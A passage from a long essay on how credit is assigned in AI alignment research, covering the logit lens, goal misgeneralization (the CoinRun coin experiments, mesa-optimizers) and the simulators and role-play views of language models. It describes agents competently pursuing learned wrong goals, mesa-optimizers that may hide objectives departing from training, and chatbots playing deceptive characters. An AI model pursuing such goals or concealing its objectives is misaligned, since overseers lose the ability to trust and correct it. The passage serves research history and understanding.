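| 2 | (1, 0.8) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| 3 (last) | (0, 2) | 2% | 12% | 87% |

After layer 1 the logits are 2, 1 and 0, so "million" ranks first. The prediction is less certain after layer 2, and the comma ranks first after layer 3. These numbers are invented, but nostalgebraist saw a similar pattern in GPT-2 on a sentence from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The top prediction was "million" at first and a comma at the end, while the correct word was "billion".

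### What the post showed

The post's main example was the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1,600 activations per token. The earliest layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the prediction of the next token was usually fairly good, and the later layers refined it. After "an aut", for example, the prediction was "oreceptor" before it changed to the correct "oregressive".

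What happened to the input surprised nostalgebraist more. After the first layer, the activations already looked more like the final prediction than like the word the model had just read, rather than changing gradually from one to the other. Two readers suggested also measuring the distance from the input, which made the jump look smaller and showed that rare words such as "plasma" remained noticeably more visible in later layers. The post now includes these plots and an acknowledgment that the original picture was misleading.

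It also explains why the lens might not have worked. A model could rotate its activations at every layer and still compute the same thing, and then W_U would turn the middle layers into gibberish. nostalgebraist thought two features of the training setup discourage this. Each layer only adds to what it receives, and a penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

### The earlier paper on BERT

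By January 2020, Kao, Wu and colleagues (*BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*) had applied a trained model's output layer to the activations of every earlier layer. Like the logit lens, this needed no extra training. Their main model was BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words in a sentence. When they gave it "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", layers 8 and 9 returned the sentence intact and most of the others came close. In most of the models they tried, the middle layers recovered more than 80 percent of the input tokens.

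Neither method takes more computation than the other, but the results differ. Decoding BERT's layers produced the words already in the sentence, while decoding GPT-2's almost never did. Much of the difference probably comes from what the two models learn to do. BERT's output layer produces the token at its own position, so recovering the input is a good prediction for BERT. Kao's group therefore has priority for the operation, and the post, as far as these sources show, has priority for using it to track how a model like GPT-2 arrives at its prediction of the next word.

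The dates implied by Saphra and Wiegreffe's references, 2020 for the post and 2022 for an academic counterpart, therefore need correcting. In the post, nostalgebraist claimed only to have "not seen" the observation elsewhere, and there is no sign that they knew of the BERT paper. The commenter asked people to cite both the post and the paper. Nostalgebraist has edited the post for other reasons, but its text still doesn't mention Kao.

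Two parts of the idea are older. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) argued that networks whose layers add to their input tend to refine their features step by step. Engineers working on "early exit", which saves computation by stopping before the last layer, had been taking predictions from middle layers since at least 2016, though they usually trained the network to make them.

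### Three groups that read middle layers

Geva, Schuster and colleagues published *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* in December 2020, four months after the post. They multiplied pieces of a model's weights by its output matrix to find which next words each piece makes more likely. In the upper layers, up to 3.5 percent of the pieces had a top-ranked token that matched the next word of the text that activated them most strongly, against 0.0004 percent by chance. The researchers called it naive to assume that all layers use the same space, and nostalgebraist had the same worry about rotations.

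Their follow-up paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), applies the step to the activations themselves. Apart from the rescaling, the formula is the same as the logit lens's. The group credit it to their own 2020 paper and don't cite the post. They may well have reached it independently, since they started from weights rather than activations, but going by the dates, they could have seen the post.

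The 2022 paper's main contribution is its analysis of the smaller vectors that make up each update. Geva's group split each update into thousands of these vectors and asked graduate students to look for a common theme among the tokens each one promotes. In one model, the students matched 55 percent of these tokens to a theme, against 23 percent for random vectors. Strengthening ten of the vectors in GPT-2 nearly halved the share of toxic completions.

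The second group tried to repair the lens, which fails on some models. In a follow-up notebook in 2021, nostalgebraist had reported that it failed on GPT-Neo. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit the post with introducing the method and the notebook with finding this failure. They also found that on BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo, they found that the lens systematically favoured some tokens, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large model from one family differed by 0.0068 bits.

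Their correction adds a learned matrix A and a learned constant b for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

Suppose layer 1 of the toy model stored its two numbers in reverse order, giving activations of (0, 1). The plain lens would then give the comma 67 percent, and a matrix A that swaps the numbers would restore "million". If the later layers added (0, 1) to the activations for every text, the constant b would correct for it. Belrose's group train A and b to match the model's own final prediction rather than the correct next word, so that training doesn't reward the lens for learning information the model lacks. The tuned lens had much lower bias and predicted text better than the plain one on every model they tried.

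The third group used middle layers to change what the model writes. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023; accepted at ICLR 2024) compares the last layer's prediction with that of an earlier layer, usually the one that differs from it most, and favours tokens whose probability has risen. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has probability 0.5 at both layers, while "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.4. The ordinary model answers Seattle, but DoLa answers Olympia because its probability rose eightfold while Seattle's stayed the same. On TruthfulQA's open-ended questions, DoLa raised a score for true and informative answers by 12 to 17 points across four LLaMA models.

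Da Silva and colleagues later found that Chuang's group had computed some of the multiple-choice scores without the final softmax. After correction, LLaMA 7B's gain on one of these scores fell from 23 points to 11. Of nine other models, only Pythia improved much on TruthfulQA. In the models they plotted, the right and wrong answers became likely at the same layer, which leaves little to gain from contrasting layers.

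Chuang's group cite the early-exit researchers for reading middle layers, and Kao for showing that this works without special training. Their reference list includes neither the LessWrong post nor the tuned lens paper. They reached the idea another way, and they credit an earlier source than most people do.

| Work | Date | Source given for reading a middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Kao and colleagues | January 2020 | None, presented as new |
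| *interpreting GPT* | August 2020 | None, "not seen made elsewhere" |
| Geva and colleagues | March 2022 | Their own 2020 paper |
| Belrose and colleagues | March 2023 | The post |
| Chuang and colleagues | September 2023 | Early-exit research and Kao |

### How the name gathers credit

Later writers have treated the post as the origin of the other work in this table. Belrose and colleagues write that Geva's 2022 paper "used" the logit lens. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say that nostalgebraist first introduced it, and list Geva's papers among the early applications. Da Silva's group describe DoLa as "built on" it. These statements are fair as descriptions of the mathematics, but they read like claims about influence, and neither Geva's 2022 paper nor DoLa acknowledges drawing on the logit lens. Saphra and Wiegreffe avoid the problem by citing the post, Geva's 2022 paper and DoLa together for "methods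 like the logit lens".

A short name makes this kind of regrouping easy. Kao's group called their procedure "probing by output layer", and Geva's group wrote about distributions over the vocabulary. "Logit lens" was the only good short name for the operation, and it led back to the post that had it in its title. The name "representation engineering" worked against a forum author, because it came from a later paper and was extended to cover Turner's activation addition.

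Later methods have also used "lens" in their names, which gives their readers a reason to look up the logit lens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) lists the tuned lens and the "Backward Lens", which applies the idea to gradients, the signals used to adjust a network during training. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for non-experts, includes the logit lens and takes part of its name from it.

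The tuned lens is a closer test because Belrose's group say that Din and others proposed a relatively similar method at the same time. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* and *LLM Microscope* (2025) credit Belrose alone when they introduce the learned correction. The name is probably part of the reason, though a convenient software package could have had the same effect.

### Other explanations

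The post came with a notebook that anyone could run in a browser, and a second notebook in 2021 extended it to models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. This must have helped the post gain credit at first, but the 2022 paper, the tuned lens and DoLa all came with code too. Authors have kept citing the post even though a commenter later reported that changes to a software library had affected the first notebook. *LLM Microscope* gives the whole method in one line of algebra, so researchers hardly need anyone's code.

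Neither the post's method nor the BERT paper's needs training, so ease of use doesn't distinguish them. It does help explain why people still use the plain lens even though the tuned lens is better. The plain lens takes a minute to apply, while the tuned lens requires a training run for each model, or at least for a closely related one. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls the plain lens "a standard readout, with a well-documented failure at middle layers".

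The post had no rival in its findings, but the BERT paper contained the same operation. Kao's group used it mainly to argue that they could duplicate layers to make a model deeper, which raised scores slightly on two benchmarks. They were also studying a different sort of model. Researchers who later worked on GPT-like models recognized their own question in nostalgebraist's title. It is therefore impossible to tell how much the name alone mattered, because people who study GPT might have overlooked a paper about BERT even if Kao's group had called their procedure a lens.

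The forum's readers probably mattered as well. Dozens of later LessWrong posts, published from September 2020 to July 2026, link to this one, so people who entered interpretability through the forum were likely to come across it early.

### How papers in 2025 and 2026 cite the post

Most of the recent papers mentioned here cite "nostalgebraist, 2020" as they would any other author and year, so a forum pseudonym seems to be no obstacle to citation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which uses the lens to find where a model suppresses the right answer when counting letters, is typical. None of these papers mentions Kao when introducing the method. There are too few of them to establish a rate, but they suggest that the commenter's request had little effect.

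Some papers give little credit for the lens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has a footnote crediting a blog post with introducing it, with the web address but not the author. An appendix to *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) uses the name in its heading with no reference beside it. The paper may cite the source earlier, since papers normally cite a method only where it first comes up. But the heading shows how the term can become ordinary vocabulary, as "sparse autoencoder" is starting to.

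A citation also doesn't prove that anyone consulted the post. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites nostalgebraist for taking activations before layer normalization. In the post, nostalgebraist describes taking them after that step, but before the learned adjustment that follows it. This can change the probabilities the lens produces, so someone who copied the method from the paper would not be reproducing the one in the post.

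*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* divides the credit most carefully. It cites the post for the lens, Belrose for the learned correction, Geva for reading the parts of a layer, and research from 2017 and 2018 for the idea of step-by-step refinement. It does not cite Kao for the operation itself, which would take one more reference.

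## An argument before the experiments: goal misgeneralization

The logit lens has had one name since 2020, which makes it easy to trace to its author. Goal misgeneralization got its current name only in 2022. Alignment researchers had described the problem three years earlier, before they had seen it happen, in terms of "inner alignment" and "robustness". The team that later demonstrated it first called it "objective robustness failure", then borrowed the current term from a colleague. The people involved mostly knew each other and cited each other carefully, so neglect explains little of how credit was assigned.

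### Three ways to miss a coin

In reinforcement learning, researchers train a system (the agent) by giving it a numerical reward for some outcomes of its actions. In the computer game CoinRun, for example, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. If its designers want it to collect the coin, it can fail in three ways.

| Failure | What happens | Reward |
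|---|---|---|
| Misspecified reward | The designers mistakenly reward reaching the right-hand wall. The agent runs past the coin to the wall. | High |
| Loss of ability | The designers reward the coin. In unfamiliar levels the agent falls into lava or gets stuck. | Low |
| Goal misgeneralization | The designers reward the coin, which sat by the right-hand wall in every training level. When they move it, the agent clears the obstacles and runs past the coin to the wall. | Low |

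The agent does the same thing on screen in the top and bottom rows, and only the reward differs. In the bottom row, the designers rewarded the right thing, but the agent learned something else that had always coincided with it.

A competent agent with the wrong goal is more worrying than an incompetent one, because it can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes. The usual remedies may also fail. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts how the world responds to its actions and one that predicts how much reward each outcome brings. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model only helps the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

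### The argument of 2019

The main precursor is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a long conceptual report that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues published both as a sequence of forum posts and as an arXiv preprint dated June 2019.

Hubinger's group call a system an optimizer if it searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights for ones that earn a good score. The network it finds is usually not an optimizer, but it might solve its task by running its own search, for example by comparing possible plans. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word that someone had proposed as the opposite of "meta".

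A mesa-optimizer has its own objective, which the programmers did not write. They chose only the training objective, and training kept whatever network did well on it. The group uses "inner alignment" for the problem of making the network's objective match the training objective, and "outer alignment" for the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers want.

Their analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced brains that care about other things, so that some people decide not to have children. They warn that it wouldn't survive intense scrutiny. They also offer a thought experiment. An agent learns to find the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. Two objectives then fit its experience equally well:

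- 1 if it reached a door, 0 otherwise
- 1 if it reached something red, 0 otherwise

In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might go to a door or to a red object. In the second case, "Risks from Learned Optimization" says, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". This describes goal misgeneralization three years before the problem had that name.

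The report partly renamed an existing idea. Earlier forum discussions had used the term "optimization daemons", and Yudkowsky had written a page on them in 2016. Hubinger's group thought the term made networks sound too much like people and said they hoped to replace it. They also described inner misalignment as a kind of "reward-result gap", a notion they credited to Jan Leike and others.

Mikulik (2019), one of the report's co-authors, then wrote a post about the clause, *2-D Robustness*, published on 30 August. He distinguished two ways a mesa-optimizer can do badly in a new situation: it may break, or it may competently achieve a different objective. He proposed treating robustness as two quantities, one for capabilities and one for alignment, and concluded that more robustness isn't always good. For some systems, he wrote, we might prefer total confusion to competence at the wrong thing.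 Mikulik said that he had developed the framing with three of his co-authors on the report, and that the two kinds of failure corresponded to what Paul Christiano had called benign and malign failures.

He admitted that there was no obvious way to measure the two quantities. The comments under *2-D Robustness* discussed the same problem. A reader asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure. Someone suggested robots that plan by searching, but whose search is too weak for an unfamiliar setting. The reader wasn't sure this helped, because one can always describe a clumsy robot as perfectly pursuing some odd objective. The reply was that people can often tell incompetence from bad aims in practice, and can run experiments to check.

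By the end of September 2019 the forum also had designs for experiments, but there were still no results. Hubinger had suggested a maze in which the goal is always in the same place during training, and Matthew Barnett had suggested a game with keys and chests.

### Moving the coin

The results came from a group that met through AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on modified versions of Procgen, a set of simple games that generate new levels automatically. Koch and Langosco had each independently thought of demonstrating the problem. Lee Sharkey, who later co-wrote the forum report on sparse autoencoders, thought of the CoinRun experiment.

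The agent trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. Its only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was then put in random places, the agent still got through the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often hit it by accident as it runs right. Langosco's group estimated how often by making the coin invisible, and found that the trained agent missed a visible coin slightly less often. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. The study suggests that this small advantage might come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent got the coin in most levels, so the evidence for a wrong goal is that it did barely better than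 an agent that wasn't looking for the coin.

Langosco's group reported several further results:

- Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.
- In Hubinger's maze, an agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. It kept relying on location even when the cheese moved around a small region during training, and stopped only when the region was quite large.
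- In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials.
- In Barnett's game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the team reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

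The choice between the line and the gem is almost the same as the 2019 thought experiment about red doors. In both, an object's colour and its kind go together in training and are separated later. The thought experiment left open which the agent would follow, and the trained agent followed colour. Nobody could have predicted that result, or the effect of the 2 percent, from the argument alone. The experiments also showed that the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimates future reward had learned to value a location, a difference that wasn't part of the argument.

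In the first version of the paper, the team claimed only to have shown that such failures exist, not that they will occur in problems people care about. They also noted that other goals, such as reaching a tall wall, could explain some of the behaviour, and ran extra tests that favoured "move right" as the explanation.

### A definition that needed academics

The first version used the word "objective" informally, and its authors said that a formal definition was beyond the project's scope. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, joined after the preprint and proposed one based on a 2018 paper by Laurent Orseau and others. It compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. On one, the agent is pursuing some reward R. On the other, it is a "device" d that follows fixed responses without pursuing anything:

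p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × η(d)

Here η is how likely the researcher considers each reward or device beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is larger on average than p_dev(τ).

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a row of seven squares and takes three steps. Its goal is equally likely to be the left end or the right end, and it steps towards its goal 90 percent of the time. The only device moves left or right at random. If the agent steps right three times, p_agt is ½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 0.365, and p_dev is 0.5³ = 0.125. Because p_agt is higher, the path counts as goal-directed, and if the coin was at the left end, this is goal misgeneralization. If the agent steps right, left and right, p_agt is 0.045, which is lower than p_dev, so the failure counts as a loss of ability.

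This partly answers the objection under Mikulik's post. One can still invent a reward that makes any path look deliberate, but a strange reward starts with a low probability. However, the verdict depends on which goals and devices the researcher lists. The team tested the definition on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid, where they could calculate the sums, but not on the agents they had trained to play games. They also conceded that dividing everything into agents and devices is somewhat restrictive.

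### Academic neighbours

Machine learning researchers had known for years that models pick up unreliable cues. An image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may not recognise one on a beach. Robert Geirhos and others called this shortcut learning in a 2020 review, which Langosco's group cite. Langosco's group do not cite the work on causal confusion, a similar problem in imitation learning. For example, a system that learns to drive by watching people may learn to brake when the dashboard's brake light comes on, because the light and the braking always occur together.

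Even the evolutionary analogy has an academic precedent. Langosco's group credits Satinder Singh and others, who in 2010 compared learned proxy goals to food and other things animals pursue instead of reproduction. Singh's group also found that an agent with limited time or computing power often earns more of the true reward by pursuing a proxy.

An academic could reasonably ask whether goal misgeneralization is just shortcut learning in a game. Langosco's group answered that a shortcut explains why a model fails in new conditions, but not how. The model may become helpless, or it may skilfully pursue the wrong goal, and the consequences are very different. This answer works well for agents that take many actions in a row, but less well for classifiers, where the group acknowledged that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate. They claimed only that no previous academic work had focused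 on goal misgeneralization, which seems fair given how much older work on unreliable cues they cite.

### DeepMind's examples

The term came from Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who had advised Langosco's team. He and his colleagues released their own paper on 4 October 2022. Three days later, the blog post *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) contrasted the problem with specification gaming, in which a system exploits a badly chosen reward.

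Shah's group contributed a wider range of examples. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert that did so. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway. In another, they gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, a prompt containing worked examples of sums in which it had to ask for missing values. Gopher learned from these examples, without any reward, to ask questions, and it kept asking redundant ones when nothing was missing. In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post about the paper, the group argue from the Gopher example that the problem can occur in any learning system.

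The examples differ in how much they show about ordinary training. When Maximilian Kaufmann asked on the forum whether the results had needed "coaxing", Shah replied from memory that the sphere example and one involving OpenAI's InstructGPT had needed none. In a different example, an agent had to collect shields against monsters early on and apples later, but it kept collecting shields. The researchers knew from the start what they wanted this example to show, and had to adjust the setup quite a bit to get clean results. An example built this way is still a real failure, but it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

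InstructGPT's example is hard to classify for a different reason. The model gave helpful answers to harmful questions. Its goal misgeneralized if the people who rated its answers in training would have preferred a polite refusal, but the reward was wrong if they would have preferred the harmful answer. Nobody can tell which without knowing how the raters would have judged a refusal, which they may never have seen. A forum post, *Outer vs inner misalignment*, makes a similar point about agents that move to a new setting, such as from a simulation to the real world. When the new setting is very different, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward to it, which makes it unclear whether the reward or the learned goal was at fault.

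### Why the name changed

The first version of Langosco's paper came out in May 2021, and the team presented it at ICML that year as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In June they explained on the forum that they hadn't called the problem inner misalignment because many readers associated that term with mesa-optimizers, and they did not want anyone to think they had found the first one. They had not looked for search inside the network, and an agent can learn to run to the right without it.

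They weren't satisfied with "objective robustness" either and invited people to discuss the vocabulary. They contrasted two approaches. Hubinger's examines a model's internal structure to see whether it has an objective that differs from the training objective. The other, which they credited to Shah, considers only whether a model does competent but unwanted things outside its training conditions. They pointed out that an objective inferred purely from behaviour is hard to pin down, since by that standard even a bottle cap has one. They therefore thought of failures as lying on a spectrum between lost abilities and wrong goals.

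Shah strongly preferred the second approach, though he added that his preference was not independent evidence, because the post's description of that approach came from his own talks and comments. Another reader wanted to keep "inner alignment" for all such failures and use "mesa-optimization failures" for cases where a model really contains a search.

A year later the ICML version had a new title and a footnote saying that the authors had adopted "goal misgeneralization" from Shah's forthcoming paper. The authors thank him in the acknowledgements for proposing the term. The footnote doesn't explain the switch, but the arguments of 2021 suggest that the new term was chosen because it describes what the system does without committing anyone to a view about optimizers inside networks. It probably also sounded more familiar to machine learning researchers, who already talked about generalization.

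The paper that borrowed the term appeared in the conference proceedings before the paper that the term came from was public. Citing the preprint by its current title and original date, 2021, also makes the term look a year older than it is.

### Whether it is the same idea as inner misalignment

A fair way to compare goal misgeneralization with inner misalignment is to look for cases that fit only one of the terms. The CoinRun agent is a case of goal misgeneralization however its network works internally. By the strict 2019 definition, it is also a case of inner misalignment only if the network searches for ways to achieve an objective, which nobody has shown. Conversely, Hubinger's group allowed that, early in training, a mesa-optimizer's objective might differ from the training objective even on the training data. That would be inner misalignment but not goal misgeneralization, because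 the mismatch is already present before the model faces new situations.

The two terms still overlap heavily. The red-door agent fits both, and replacing "mesa-optimiser" with "agent" in Mikulik's description of the second failure gives the definition of goal misgeneralization. Dropping the requirement of a search left the idea the same, but it was useful because it let people run experiments without first solving the harder problem of finding objectives inside networks.

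Forum users have never settled on one meaning of "goal misgeneralization". *Levels of goals and alignment* treats it as one type of inner misalignment and failures involving mesa-optimizers as another. A critic of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* thought that "misgeneralization" was a misleading word and that the paper had used it for two separate problems. In one, a system learns the concept its designers intended but takes it to unexpected extremes. In the other, the system never learns the concept. Someone replied that the first problem was a misspecified reward and that only the second should be called misgeneralization.

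### What the new term did to credit

Langosco's group followed nearly all of Olah's principles. They cite Mikulik's post, Hubinger's report, Yudkowsky's page and several other blog and forum posts, and they say which experiments came from Hubinger and Barnett. However, they misdate Hubinger's maze post to 2020. He published it in September 2019, so his idea looks a year newer than it was.

Later authors mostly use the new name. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, one of the early papers to adopt it, cites Shah and Langosco for the definition. So does *The Veto Variable* (2026), which credits Langosco's group with demonstrating the problem and Shah's with companion examples. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites Shah for goal misgeneralization and Hubinger for "outer alignment". An MIT course outline, *Week 3*, keeps the older term as the heading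 and lists goal misgeneralization under it, next to mesa-optimization and deceptive alignment. Four texts are too few to show how the whole field cites, but all four use the new term, and none of the three papers mentions Mikulik where it explains the problem.

Hubinger's group have lost less credit, because people still use the terms they coined, though in a narrower sense. *The Veto Variable* describes goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization as two distinct routes to a bad goal. In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns a reasonable goal in the wrong setting. In mesa-optimization, an internal optimizer has an objective that departs outright from the training objective, and it may hide this. Hubinger's report covers both, and its red-door agent is plainly an example of goal misgeneralization. A reader who learns the subject from the 2026 paper will credit the 2019 report with the hidden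 optimizer and the 2022 papers with the agent that runs to the wrong object.

The 2022 papers have a strong claim to credit for demonstrating and naming goal misgeneralization, and Langosco's paper also has one for defining it formally. A full account of the idea would also need to cite either Hubinger's report or Mikulik's post. Someone who searches the literature for "goal misgeneralization" is unlikely to find either, since neither contains the phrase. The easiest way to find them is through the footnote in Langosco's paper, which gives the older term.

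## Credit for a way of seeing: simulators and role play

Some contributions to alignment are ways of describing existing systems. Such descriptions are much harder to test by experiment than the argument about wrong goals, which Langosco's group could test by moving a coin. One prominent description of this kind is *Simulators*, which the pseudonymous writer janus posted on LessWrong on 2 September 2022 while working at Conjecture. Within nine months, two academic papers had described language models in much the same way. One doesn't mention the post, and the other cites it and adopts its vocabulary.

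### The view in the post

Earlier alignment writers sorted imagined AI systems by what they were built to do. Agents pursue goals, oracles answer questions truthfully, genies carry out commands, and tools do one job. In *Simulators*, janus argues that models such as GPT-3 fit none of these categories. GPT-3 can behave like any of them with the right prompt, but its developers trained it only to predict the next token of a text.

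A predictor can also generate text if the user repeatedly samples a token from its prediction and adds it to the text. janus calls a model used this way a simulator and the things that appear in its text simulacra. Simulacra may be people with plans or things without plans, such as rocks and weather.

The post's main analogy is with physics. The laws of physics govern everything a student does during an exam, but if the student fails, nobody says the laws of physics failed the exam. In the same way, a wrong answer on a benchmark belongs to the character the prompt set up, and a different prompt might produce a character who gets it right.

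The post makes two further arguments. The first, the "prediction orthogonality thesis", is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any aims, at any level of competence up to the model's own limit. The second is that the model doesn't want to predict well. An agent that did might write dull text because it is easier to predict, or resist being switched off. But in training, the model predicts text that already exists and isn't scored on the consequences of what it writes, so it isn't rewarded for making future text easier to predict. janus contrasts this with an image generator that was judged on its own pictures and learned to keep anime characters' hands out of sight, because hands are hard to draw.

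Both arguments assume that the trained model does what its training objective rewards, which Hubinger's report calls being inner-aligned.

### Agent models

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), by the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, starts from the mistakes that models make. In one example, a model writes that the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she always made it for them, two claims that no author with coherent beliefs would make together.

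Andreas claims that a model predicting text sometimes infers part of what the writer, or a person mentioned in the text, believes, wants and intends, and that these inferences affect what the model writes.

He first tested this with a small network and 10,000 invented encyclopedia articles, each a list of ten statements by one author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. The network received no information about who wrote each article.

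Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and an article opens with a statement from set A. A B-type author couldn't have written it, and an A-type author is twice as likely as an O-type one, who picks from set A only half the time. The chance that the author is O-type is therefore 1/3, and the chance that the next statement comes from set B is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. After five statements from set A, that chance falls to 1/66, so predicting the next statement well requires inferring the author's type from the earlier ones.

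A simple classifier that read the activations of Andreas's network at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy. If each token is one statement, this is about as well as any classifier could do, because one O-type author in sixteen draws the first five statements from a single set. When Andreas started the network with the average activations for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89 percent of the time.

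Andreas argues that the network as a whole has no beliefs, because its articles contradict one another. He says that only the individual agents modelled in a given text have beliefs, which is the distinction janus drew between simulator and simulacra.

Andreas's evidence from realistic models comes from earlier experiments. In 2017 Alec Radford and others trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found one neuron that predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a review's rating was good or bad. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. On TruthfulQA, a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of true answers from about 38 to 58 percent, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20 percent. Andreas concedes that such results show only limited aspects of belief and desire.

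### Role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, wanted a way to talk about chatbots with everyday words such as "believes" without implying that chatbots are like people. They offer two metaphors. In the simpler one, the chatbot plays a character, which its hidden opening instructions describe and the conversation goes on to change. In the other, it is a simulator that keeps many possible characters in play at once, which they call a superposition of simulacra. (This has nothing to do with superposition in the sense of features that share neurons.)

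Shanahan's group illustrate the second metaphor with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't normally choose one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer rules out some objects. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. The group think the chatbot likewise doesn't commit to a single character.

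Their framing also lets them separate three kinds of falsehood by what happens when a user regenerates the answer:

- If the chatbot is making something up, its answers will vary widely.
- If it is playing an honest character with outdated information, it will keep giving the same wrong answer, for example that France are football world champions when Argentina have since won.
- If it is playing a liar, its answers may also be consistent, but they should change with what the listener knows. A dishonest car dealer lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age.

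These are predictions, and Shanahan's group reported no experiments to test them.

### The three compared

| | *Simulators* | Andreas | Shanahan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has beliefs or aims | Some simulacra | The agents a model infers from the text, in the sense in which a robot's planning software has beliefs | Nothing, literally; a character can appear to have them |
| What training changes | Prediction brings the model closer to the rule behind its data, without necessarily making its characters better at pursuing their aims. The effect of later training is an open question. | Text alone can teach a model how states of mind lead to text. A few documents labelled with their authors' beliefs and goals might help. | Fine-tuning makes chatbots less harmful but may make them less creative, and may blur the line between simulator and character |
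| What one should observe | Success or failure at a task depends heavily on the prompt, and the model doesn't try to make text easier to predict | Activations encode the writer's state, and editing them changes the text | Regenerated replies differ in revealing ways |

All three hold that a model trained on many people's writing has no single set of aims, and that the text so far determines which characters appear. They also differ less over "role play" than they seem to. In *Simulators*, janus rejects the idea that GPT is a role-player because the word suggests somebody behind the mask. Shanahan's group keep the word but share this reservation. They compare the chatbot to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, and deny that the underlying model has an agenda of its own.

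The largest disagreement is about what happens inside the model. Andreas's claims are about activations, so probing a particular model and finding nothing could refute them for that model. Shanahan's group explicitly takes no position on whether the model represents its characters internally. Only janus argues from training incentives and uses the orthogonality thesis.

### What the academics cited

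Andreas cites neither *Simulators* nor any other forum post, but there is no sign that he took the idea from the forum. He thanks the reviewers of EMNLP, an ACL conference, for comments on early versions, so he had a draft before December 2022 and quite possibly before the post appeared. His paper also builds on probing work he had been doing since at least 2021. Rediscovery fits best of the four possible relations between an earlier and a later work.

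Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College and DeepMind, and his colleagues drew on the post and credited it. Their May 2023 preprint cites janus for the idea of simulacra, both in the introduction and where they explain it. It also cites a LessWrong post by Cleo Nardo on the characters a model learns from its training data. It does not cite Andreas, whose paper is the closest academic work.

Those are the references in the preprint. The later version in *Nature*, *Role Play with Large Language Models*, which Google DeepMind lists under 8 November 2023, has the same three authors. Its references may differ, because journals often change a paper's references before publication.

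For the idea that a model's possible continuations branch like a multiverse, the preprint cites a 2021 paper by Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell, who are also two of the preprint's three authors. Their shared authorship is very strong evidence that the earlier work influenced the later one. It also meant that they were credited in *Nature* as authors, not only through a citation.

The benefit is partly lost when people cite the paper, because the usual "Shanahan et al." omits both their names. Shanahan gives their full names when he summarises the role-play view on his web page *Large Language Models*.

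The preprint refers to janus only by that name and doesn't mention any connection between janus and any of the authors, so credit for *Simulators* depends on the citation.

### Older sources

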